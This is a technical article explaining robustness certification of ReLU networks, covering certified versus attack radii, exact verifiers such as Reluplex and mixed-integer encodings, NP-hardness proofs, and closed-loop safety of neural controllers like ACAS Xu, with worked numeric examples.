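# Exact and under-approximated robustness certification of neural networks, and its use in proving learned controllers safe

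## What a robustness certificate proves

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof instead of testing to establish how a trained neural network behaves. Its standard product is the robustness certificate, a proof that the network's output stays acceptable for every input in a specified set. The set is typically one known input, such as a photograph, and all slightly altered versions of it. There are far too many of these to test one at a time, so the proof has to cover them together.

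Research on such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network gets wrong even though a person can barely tell them from the originals. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's output from red light to green light. The same mathematics applies when the network's output is a command that steers an aircraft or a robot. The certificate is then only one part of the safety argument, because each command moves the aircraft or robot and so changes the network's next input.

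### Networks, perturbations and properties

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W of trained weights, adds a vector b of trained offsets, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the layer outputs ReLU(Wz + b). The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Each ReLU is a neuron, on when its argument is positive and off otherwise. If no neuron switches between on and off over the input set, the network is a linear function plus a constant on that set, and its minimum is easy to find. Unstable neurons, which can be on for some inputs in the set and off for others, make the minimum hard to find.

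The set is usually a ball around a nominal input x₀. The l-infinity ball of radius r contains every x whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most r. For an image, this means that all pixels may change at once, each by up to r and independently of the others. The ball's shape depends on how distance is measured. In two dimensions, it is a square for l-infinity, a circle for l2 (ordinary straight-line distance) and a diamond for l1 (the sum of the absolute changes), as illustrated in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020).

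In most cases, "acceptable" can be defined to mean that some score y stays above 0. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest, so the right class beats a rival exactly when its score minus the rival's is positive. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) appends one more linear layer to the network to compute these differences, so the verifier only has to check the sign of the outputs. With several rivals, y is the smallest difference, which researchers call the margin. For a steering network that must never command more than 10 degrees, y could be 10 minus the commanded angle. The verifier must then determine whether the minimum of y over the whole ball is greater than 0.

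### Three radii

The robust radius is the largest perturbation size below which no perturbed input violates the property. It depends on the network, the nominal input, the property and the way distance is measured, and it exists whether or not anybody can compute it. It has several names in the literature. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call it the maximal safe radius, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) call it the robustness radius in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) call it the minimum adversarial distortion, since it is also the distance to the nearest violation.

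Often nobody can compute it in reasonable time, and then two other radii stand in for it. A certified radius is one that a verifier has proved safe. An attack radius is the size of a perturbation that somebody has found and that does violate the property. Whatever the quality of the methods behind them, these numbers fall in a fixed order:

certified radius ≤ robust radius ≤ attack radius.

The left inequality needs only a correct proof, and the right one only an input that really does violate the property.

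Verifiers generally check the ball of one given radius r, so Liu and colleagues use binary search to find the robust radius. They start with the interval from 0 to 0.256 and test the midpoint. If the verifier proves the midpoint safe, it becomes the new lower end; otherwise, it becomes the new upper end. The search stops once the ends are within 0.001 of each other, after about nine calls. An exact verifier gives the robust radius to within that tolerance. A verifier that sometimes fails to prove true properties gives a smaller radius, but that radius is still safe because the search reports only radii that the verifier has proved.

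### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with one input, two neurons and one output:

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5·ReLU(x)

The nominal input is x = 0, where y = 0.5, and the property is that y stays above 0. The function has three pieces, depending on which neurons are on. Below x = −1, both neurons are off and y is 1.5. Between −1 and 0, only the first is on, and y = 0.5 − x, which is never less than 0.5. Above 0, both are on and y = 0.5 − 0.5x, which falls to zero at x = 1. The nearest violation is at distance 1, so the robust radius is 1.

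Now suppose that the network were too large for this and that a verifier used interval arithmetic, the simplest sound method there is. Interval arithmetic replaces every quantity by a range that is certain to contain it and then calculates with the ends of the ranges. Let x lie between −r and r, with r at most 1. Then ReLU(x + 1) lies between 1 − r and 1 + r, and ReLU(x) between 0 and r. The smallest y compatible with these ranges comes from subtracting as much as possible and adding as little as possible: 1.5 − (1 + r) + 0.5·0, or

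y ≥ 0.5 − r.

This is positive for every r below 0.5. The certified radius is therefore 0.5, half the true one.

The calculation misses the other half because it allows a combination that cannot happen. Reaching 0.5 − r requires x = r in the first neuron and x at or below 0 in the second, but both neurons take the same x as input. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses the same effect to build hard test problems. One of its constructions pairs neurons ReLU(s + b) and ReLU(s + c), with b larger than c. The first minus the second is never negative, but a method that bounds them separately may produce a negative lower limit, and the error accumulates with every pair added. Linear bounds, which keep x as a symbol, can remove some of this error, as can splitting the range of x into cases.

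An attacker can bound the radius from above by trying inputs. At x = 1.2 the output is 1.5 − 2.2 + 0.6 = −0.1, a violation, so 1.2 is an attack radius. Together the calculation and the attack give 0.5 ≤ 1 ≤ 1.2, so even someone who could not work out the exact radius would know that it lies between 0.5 and 1.2. Trying x = 1.01 gives −0.005 and narrows this range further, but no attack radius can be below 1.

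An unsuccessful search gives no such limit. Suppose a tester draws ten inputs at random from the ball of radius 1.1. The property fails only between 1 and 1.1, which is one twenty-second of the range. About 63% of the time, all ten draws will miss that stretch, and the tester will see ten positive outputs even though the ball is not safe.

### Which way each error points

Over-approximating a network's outputs leads to under-approximating its robustness. An over-approximation of the outputs is a set that contains every value that can occur and perhaps some that cannot. At r = 0.8, the example network produces values from 0.1 to 1.3, but interval arithmetic gives the wider range −0.3 to 1.7. Because the computed range includes negative values, the verifier cannot certify the network at this radius, even though every true output is positive. A looser range reaches zero at a smaller r, which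 makes the certified radius smaller.

Sampling and attacks err in the opposite direction by under-approximating the set of outputs, which makes a network look more robust than it is. For example, sampling x = −0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 gives outputs 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, which span only part of the true range. Li and colleagues describe attack and verification as approaching the same quantity from above and below, respectively. They add that an attack that always finds a violation when one exists would itself be an exact verifier.

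A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete, or exact, if it always returns "proved" or "violated" given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, since at r = 0.8 it can neither prove nor refute the property. According to *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025), a complete method computes the exact minimum and maximum of the output over the ball, while an incomplete method computes a value below the minimum and another above the maximum.

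Usage of "complete" varies. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. They point out that, oddly, this definition covers a program that merely searches for violations and returns "true" when it finds none, since a true property has no violations to find. Such a program is not sound, because it can miss violations, so its "true" proves nothing. Completeness is useful only if the verifier is also sound.

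Incomplete verifiers can also raise false alarms. When some of them fail to prove a property, they output an input that violates it in their simplified model of the network. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such a counterexample spurious when the real network handles that input correctly. The small network has one at r = 0.8. The bound of −0.3 corresponds to x = 0.8, where the actual output is 0.1. Running the real network once on the input shows whether the violation is real.

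| Answer | What it proves | What it leaves open | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proved" at radius r, from a sound verifier | No input in the ball violates the property; the robust radius is at least r | Whether larger balls are safe | Intervals at r = 0.4: y ≥ 0.1 |
| "Unknown", or no answer within the time limit | Nothing | Whether a violation exists or the bound was too loose | Intervals at r = 0.8: y ≥ −0.3 |
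| A checked violation at distance d | The robust radius is at most d | Whether a nearer violation exists | x = 1.2: y = −0.1 |
| A search that finds no violation | Only that the inputs it tried are fine | All other inputs in the ball | Ten random draws at r = 1.1 |
| The exact robust radius | Both limits at once | Other nominal inputs, other properties, other kinds of perturbation | 1 |

The answers in the table also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network on it, but accepting a claim of "proved" usually means trusting the program that made it, which may contain mistakes even if its algorithm is sound. The rules of the annual competition for these tools reflect this difference. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers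 generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. Troxell and colleagues are concerned about cases in which no tool finds a violation, because the organisers then assume that the tools are sound and treat the property as true. Their own test problems, whose answers they know by construction, exposed several numerical tolerance problems and an implementation bug in popular verifiers.

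Weng and colleagues measured the width of the bracket on real networks by computing all three radii for small classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. They averaged each radius over 100 test images, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target for each image. They computed the certified radii with a fast linear bounding method and the exact radii with Reluplex, an early complete verifier.

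| Network (hidden layers × neurons) | Certified | Exact | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 20 | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 2 × 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 1 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | infeasible | 0.1291 |

On the two small networks, the radius found by the attack was within 4 and 19 percent of the exact radius, while the certified radius was two and a half to three times too small. The same may not hold for the large network, where the attack and certified radii differ by a factor of four and the exact radius was unknown. The exact radius could be close to the one the attack found, or the attack could have missed a much closer adversarial example. These figures are from 2018, and verifiers have improved a great deal since, but the same uncertainty remains wherever the exact radius is unknown.

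Liu and colleagues found a somewhat narrower gap two years later, on another small MNIST network with three layers of 30 neurons. Excluding inputs for which the incomplete verifier certified nothing, its radii were between 44 and 100 percent of the exact ones. Each exact call took 11 seconds on average, and each incomplete call took less than a second. For a larger, convolutional network, they could not obtain the exact radii even after several days of computation, so they could not tell how close the approximate radii were to the exact ones.

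The same bracket works for a whole test set. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines it for true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly at a chosen r. If a verifier certifies 60 of 100 images and an attack breaks 25 of the others, true robust accuracy is between 60 and 75 percent. The remaining 15 are robust images that the verifier failed to certify or fragile ones that the attack failed to break, in unknown proportion.

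### From one decision to a closed loop

Everything so far concerns one input and one output. A controller makes decisions again and again, and each changes what comes next. Let x(t) now stand for the state of the physical world at time step t, the positions, headings and speeds that matter. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

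x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(o(x(t))))

The observation map o turns the state x(t) into the controller's input, such as a camera image. If the controller reads the state directly, o returns x(t) unchanged. The neural network π turns the observation into a command. The plant f, the physical system described by its equations of motion, turns the current state and the command into the next state. The plant and controller together form the closed loop.

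The reachable set of this loop at time t contains all states that the loop can be in at that time from a given set of starting states. The loop is safe if no reachable set includes an unsafe state, such as a collision. Estornell and colleagues note that the exact set is typically intractable to compute, so people compute an over-approximation, as they do for the network. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the exact set contains none either.

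A certificate about π alone does not prove that the controlled system is safe. Suppose a vehicle is x metres to the right of a road's centre line, and its controller commands u = −0.1x. This controller is a ReLU network, since −0.1x = 0.1·ReLU(−x) − 0.1·ReLU(x), and a verifier can easily prove that the command points towards the centre for every x other than 0. But if the road slopes outward so that x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), then x(t+1) = 1.1x(t). The correction is too weak, and a vehicle that starts half a metre off centre is more than a metre off by the eighth step. If the dynamics are instead x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), the same controller brings the vehicle back towards the centre. The certificate is valid in both cases.

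*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) criticizes work that checks input-output properties chosen by a human designer, on the grounds that there is no principled way to tell which outputs are safe without a model of the dynamics. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) uses the now common terms "open-loop verification" for properties of the network alone and "closed-loop verification" for properties of the network with its plant, and describes closed-loop verification as often even harder.

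ACAS Xu, the best-known benchmark in the field, had this gap. It is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose designers proposed to compress its huge decision table into 45 small ReLU networks. Most verification work on these networks has checked open-loop properties, such as whether the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the closed-loop system safe. To make the proof as easy as possible, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their search usually took less than a minute to find encounters that end in a near mid-air collision. In one of them, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turns it back into that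 path.

Random testing would have had trouble finding many of these cases, which is the same sampling problem as in the one-input network, but at the scale of a real design. For comparison, Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different heights and converged, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in fourteen batches. In none of those collisions did the endangered aircraft fly faster than 343 feet per second, whereas their method found a collision with it flying at 964 feet per second.

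A camera adds a further difficulty because the images a controller receives along its path do not form a ball around any one of them. Estornell and colleagues observe that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel. A ball around the original image must then be enormous to include the new one. If a sharp edge between black and white shifts by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1, so the smallest l-infinity ball around the first image that includes the second has radius 1 and contains every possible image.

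## The first exact verifiers, and why exact answers are often unavailable

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella developed one of the earliest methods for proving properties of neural networks. Their networks used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of the ReLU. They replaced each sigmoid with straight-line pieces and passed the resulting constraints to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a general-purpose program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. When the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the original network, they refined the approximation and tried again. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that this approach could handle only networks with at most 20 hidden neurons.

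ReLU networks are easier to treat exactly because they are made of linear pieces. To check a property, a verifier searches the ball for an input at which the score y is 0 or less. Every condition in this search is linear except the ReLUs, and each ReLU becomes linear once the verifier assumes it is on or off. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ on/off combinations. Each combination leaves a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities that standard software can solve in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The property holds if none of these programs has a solution, and any solution is an input that violates it.

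The two-neuron network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5·ReLU(x) has four combinations of on and off neurons. The linear program for the combination with only the second neuron on has no solution, because x would have to be at most −1 and at least 0. The other three combinations correspond to the three pieces of the function. On the ball of radius 1.2 around 0, only the piece with both neurons on contains a violation.

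With 300 ReLUs, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, too many for any computer to check. The exact verifiers of 2017 use different methods to get the same answer as a full check while skipping most of the combinations.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a trial value and then repeatedly adjusts the variables that lie outside their permitted ranges, until all of them fit or it becomes clear that they cannot. Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, b for the argument of the ReLU and f for its output, and at first it lets them take unrelated values. It then proceeds in a loop:

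1. Run simplex on the linear constraints alone. If they have no solution even with the ReLUs ignored, this case contains no violation.
2. Otherwise, look for a neuron where f differs from max(b, 0). If there is none, the trial values describe a real violation and the search is over.
3. Repair one such neuron by changing b to match f, or f to match b. The repair may push another variable out of its range, so go back to step 1.
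4. If the same neuron keeps needing repairs, split the problem into a case where it is on (b ≥ 0) and a case where it is off (b ≤ 0), and treat each case separately. Katz and colleagues set the limit at five repairs.

The property holds if every case ends at step 1.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the loop on a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons with arguments b₁ = x and b₂ = −x and outputs f₁ and f₂, and a final output y = f₁ + f₂. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0. Since y is too small, the algorithm raises it to 0.5 and raises f₁ to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. Now f₁ is 0.5 while b₁ is still 0, but ReLU(0) = 0, so the algorithm raises b₁ to 0.5. That forces x to 0.5 and b₂ to −0.5. Because f₂ = 0 is correct for b₂ = −0.5, x = 0.5 is a solution, and the algorithm has found it without any splits.

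When a split is necessary, it can also determine whether other neurons are on or off. In the earlier two-neuron example, if the algorithm splits on the second neuron and that neuron is on, x is at least 0, so x + 1 is at least 1 and the first neuron must be on too. If the second neuron is off, x is at most 0, the first neuron's output is at most 1, and y is at least 0.5. This one split replaces the list of four combinations. On the networks that Katz and colleagues tested, splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs often fixed all the others. Their program also traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it, so it can undo several splits at once.

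In the worst case, Reluplex splits on every neuron and ends up with the full list of linear programs. The algorithm is therefore complete, and Katz and colleagues prove that it is also sound. Their program is slightly less reliable because it uses rounded, floating-point numbers for speed. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 simplex steps and recomputes its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

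Ehlers published another exact verifier, Planet, in the same year. According to Weng and colleagues, it also splits on ReLUs but relies on a SAT solver, a program for problems whose variables are all true or false.

### Ten properties of a collision avoidance system

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes and were proposed to replace a decision table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

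General-purpose solvers did poorly on these networks. In a test of eight simple problems with a four-hour limit on each, two of the four SMT solvers solved none and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

The main study then tested ten properties that matter for the design. The times below are totals over all finished networks.

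| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 109.6 |
| 2. Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 |
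| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11.1 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
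| 10. Distant intruder, another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Of the 171 queries, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a violation and 5 in a timeout. The finished queries took about ten days of computing in total. Katz and colleagues considered the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real defect. It confirmed a disagreement with the original table already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

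Run time depends heavily on the size of the input set. Property 4 restricts the distance to a band 300 feet wide and the direction to a few degrees, and its proofs took five minutes on average. Property 7, which never finished, covers every direction and heading and all distances up to 60,760 feet. In a robustness test that varied only the radius around a fixed input to one of the networks, Reluplex proved the ball of radius 0.01 safe in 6 seconds, 0.05 in 22 minutes and 0.1 in four hours. Around another input, it proved the ball of radius 0.025 safe and found a violation at 0.05, so the robust radius there lies between the two.

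All of these proofs are open-loop, so the networks could have many proved properties and still steer into the collisions that Bak and Tran found. Kaulen and colleagues report that several tools still ran on these networks in the 2025 competition, where the time limits of all queries in a benchmark can total at most six hours.

### ReLUs as yes-or-no variables

Another exact method leaves the splitting to an existing optimizer. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and companies have spent decades on software that solves such programs for scheduling and logistics. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write each unstable neuron y = ReLU(z), with z known to lie between l and u, as

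y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}.

The extra variable a records whether the neuron is on. If a = 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. The remaining condition in each case holds automatically because z lies between l and u. The encoding therefore allows exactly the pairs (z, y) that a ReLU can produce.

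For the two-neuron network at radius 0.8, the argument of the first neuron lies between 0.2 and 1.8, so that neuron is always on and needs no extra variable. The second neuron has l = −0.8 and u = 0.8. If f is its output, the program minimizes 0.5 − x + 0.5f. The minimum is 0.5 with a = 0, and 0.1 with a = 1, at x = 0.8. The exact minimum is therefore 0.1, which is positive, so the property holds at a radius where interval arithmetic failed to prove it.

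If the variable *a* may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes a linear program whose solutions include every possible behavior of the network and some impossible ones. Tjeng and colleagues note that Ehlers had used this relaxation. Optimizers solve such relaxed programs throughout their search to rule out whole groups of cases.

The encoding works well only if l and u are close to the true limits. Tjeng and colleagues first compute l and u by interval arithmetic, then run a slower linear program only for neurons that still appear unstable. For one classifier of handwritten digits, checking an image took 3.5 seconds on average. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of the two magnitudes, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. When they instead computed the limits for all possible images rather than only those in the ball, the average was 58 seconds, not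 counting about an hour of preparation. Katz and colleagues had encoded the ReLUs for Gurobi with one very large constant in place of both limits, which probably explains part of Gurobi's poor result on ACAS Xu.

On small digit classifiers, the new method found exact robust radii 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. It also determined whether a network with 4,804 ReLUs was robust on each image in the MNIST test set. Tjeng and colleagues repeated this for versions of the network trained to resist larger perturbations. The table gives the share of test images for which a violation exists within l-infinity radius r, the share that a strong attack broke, and an earlier incomplete verifier's upper bound on the first share.

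| r | Attack | Exact | Earlier upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At r = 0.1, the attack missed about one fragile image in sixteen, and at r = 0.4 it missed one in five. The incomplete verifier was too pessimistic, by a larger margin, at both values of r.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

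NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists (P ≠ NP).

The classic NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three parts, and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. Katz and colleagues showed how to build a ReLU network from any such list. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" is 1 − x, and the clause "p or q or s" is

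1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − s),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. Adding up all the clauses gives the number that are satisfied. Asking whether the network's output can equal the total number of clauses is then the same as asking whether the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

The difficulty is that network inputs can be fractions. Katz and colleagues added neurons that were supposed to exclude values far from 0 and 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that they exclude nothing between 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, each of the three parts of a clause is also ½, so they add up to 1.5 and every clause counts as satisfied. The construction would therefore give a solution for every 3-SAT problem, including those that have none.

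Sälzer and Lange repair the proof with the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which is the distance of x from ½. For x between 0 and 1, it reaches its maximum of ½ only at the two ends. This allows them to encode the whole problem in a single hidden layer. With the signs arranged so that a violation means a score of 0 or less, their network for v variables and m clauses computes

y = v/2 − Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] + Σⱼ ReLU(1 − pⱼ − qⱼ − sⱼ),

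where pⱼ, qⱼ and sⱼ are the parts of clause j. The first sum is at most v/2, and the second is never negative, so y is never below 0. It equals 0 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause has a true part.

For the clauses "A or B or C", "not A or B or not C" and "not B or C or D", the network has 2·4 + 3 = 11 neurons. At the centre, where all four inputs are ½, y is 2. If all inputs are 0, the first clause fails and y is 1. If B and C are 1 and A and D are 0, all clauses hold and y is 0.

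The permitted inputs form the l-infinity ball of radius ½ around the centre. Proving that y stays above 0 on this ball therefore proves that the 3-SAT problem has no solution, so a polynomial-time exact verifier would solve every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time. A problem with 50 variables and 200 clauses needs 300 neurons, as many as one ACAS Xu network has. Researchers now also use such encodings to test verifiers, and the 2025 competition included a benchmark named sat-relu.

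NP-completeness also requires that the problem be in NP. Katz and colleagues argued that anyone can check a violation by running the network on it, but Sälzer and Lange point out that they did not consider how many digits the input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which neurons are on and which are off as the proposed solution. Given that list, a linear program can find, in polynomial time, a violating input with reasonably few digits. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many inputs the network has.

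Restricting the network in other ways does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even if all weights and offsets are limited to one negative value, one positive value and zero. It also remains NP-hard if every ReLU receives only a single input, as long as the network may contain some linear neurons. Practically any family of networks used in applications meets these conditions.

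### Approximating the robust radius

For l1 distance, even certifying a radius guaranteed to be at least half the robust radius is hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the l1 robust radius of every ReLU network with n neurons to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n. Here the factor is the robust radius divided by the certified one, ln is the natural logarithm, and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, but this number only indicates the scale because the theorem describes what happens as networks grow.

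The proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element of a list. Weng and colleagues first explain the idea for inputs that are either 0 or 1. Each set becomes an input, which is 1 if the set is chosen. Each element becomes a neuron that outputs 1 if any chosen set contains that element. The final output is positive only if all the element neurons output 1.

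Suppose the elements are 1, 2 and 3 and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}. At the nominal input (0, 0, 0), no set is chosen and the output is 0. Choosing only the first set leaves element 3 uncovered, so the output remains 0. Choosing the first two sets covers every element and makes the output positive. The l1 distance from the nominal input is the number of chosen sets, so the nearest violation is at distance 2, the size of the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that approximating the size of the smallest cover to within (1 − o(1)) ln n is hard. The construction shows that approximating the distance to a network's nearest violation to within the same factor is also hard. Weng and colleagues extend the result to real-valued inputs.

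They also give a lower bound on run time under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, that 3-SAT needs exponentially many steps in the worst case. Under this assumption, there is a fixed c between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm can achieve the approximation in 2^(o(n^c)) steps.

The theorem covers only l1 distance, whereas most verification work uses l-infinity. It also concerns guarantees that hold for every network. A fast method may come close to the robust radius on most networks that people train, but there must be some network on which it is far off or fails to give a valid answer.

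### Smooth activation functions

A ReLU network has finitely many cases to check, so an exact answer is always possible given enough time. The same holds for networks with any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, and Sälzer and Lange show that verification is in NP for all such networks. A sigmoid has no straight pieces, so the mixed-integer encoding does not apply. Splitting its range into smaller intervals makes a linear approximation more accurate but never exact.

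For some smooth activation functions, it is unknown whether an exact verifier can exist. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and the exponential function, which appears in the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The question is still open. Isac, Zohar, Barrett and Katz showed in 2023 that, for a particular set of piecewise-smooth activation functions, an algorithm that always decides the verification problem exists if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

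Many individual properties of such networks can still be proved, because a sound bound that stays above 0 is enough. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested two verifiers on 600 robustness questions about sigmoid networks for handwritten digits. Between them, the verifiers answered 581 questions, and 544 of those answers were proofs. This approach fails when the true minimum is so close to 0 that every available bound falls on the wrong side of 0.

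### Worst cases and typical cases

Results on NP-completeness describe the hardest networks of a given size, and trained networks are often much easier. The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to the run time than the total number. Tjeng and colleagues compared five digit classifiers at l-infinity radius 0.1:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
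| Large convolutional, trained with certified bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Small convolutional, trained with certified bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Two layers of 200, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| One layer of 500, trained with another certified bound | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The slowest network has 500 neurons, about one hundredth as many as the largest. The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, yet the one trained on adversarial examples has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and takes 39 times as long. The solver also saves time if it can rule out wrong classes at the start. On average, it ruled out nearly seven of the nine for the networks in the first two rows and none for the network in the last row.

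The solver can examine far fewer cases than the number of unstable neurons would allow. With 121 unstable neurons there are about 10³⁶ possible combinations, but for that network the solver examined an average of 1.9 cases per image. For more than half of the images it did not have to branch, because tight bounds on the neurons had already settled whether the image was robust. Larger balls and less favourable training make more neurons unstable and loosen those bounds, and the number of cases can then grow exponentially.

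A complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, as Tjeng and colleagues observe, although it answers more questions when given more time. Different verifiers also leave different questions unanswered. König ran five CPU-based complete verifiers on 2,500 robustness questions about ReLU networks for handwritten digits. At least one verifier answered 1,913 of them, but all five answered only 42. On another 2,500 questions, about networks for small colour photographs, at least one verifier answered 972, and only 26 of those answers were proofs of robustness.

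## Sound bounds by relaxation, from 2018

An incomplete verifier needs only a positive lower bound on y over the ball, and from 2018 several groups published fast ways to compute one. The method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) can compute a certified radius for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, whereas Reluplex can take hours on a network with 300 neurons.

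These methods all relax the unstable ReLUs. They differ mainly in how much information they keep about the relations between neurons. Methods that keep more usually give tighter bounds and take longer.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation, the method that takes the least computation, applies interval arithmetic one layer at a time. If the inputs of a layer with weights W and biases b lie in ranges [l, u], with midpoints c = (l + u)/2 and half-widths d = (u − l)/2, then the ranges of its weighted sums have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|d, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. A ReLU maps the range [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Doing this for the whole network takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

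As in the two-neuron network, the method loses the links between neurons. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, discuss another simple case, the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the difference lies between −1 and 1, its ReLU between 0 and 1, and the sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, but the calculation gives an upper bound of 2 because x₂ is taken to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second.

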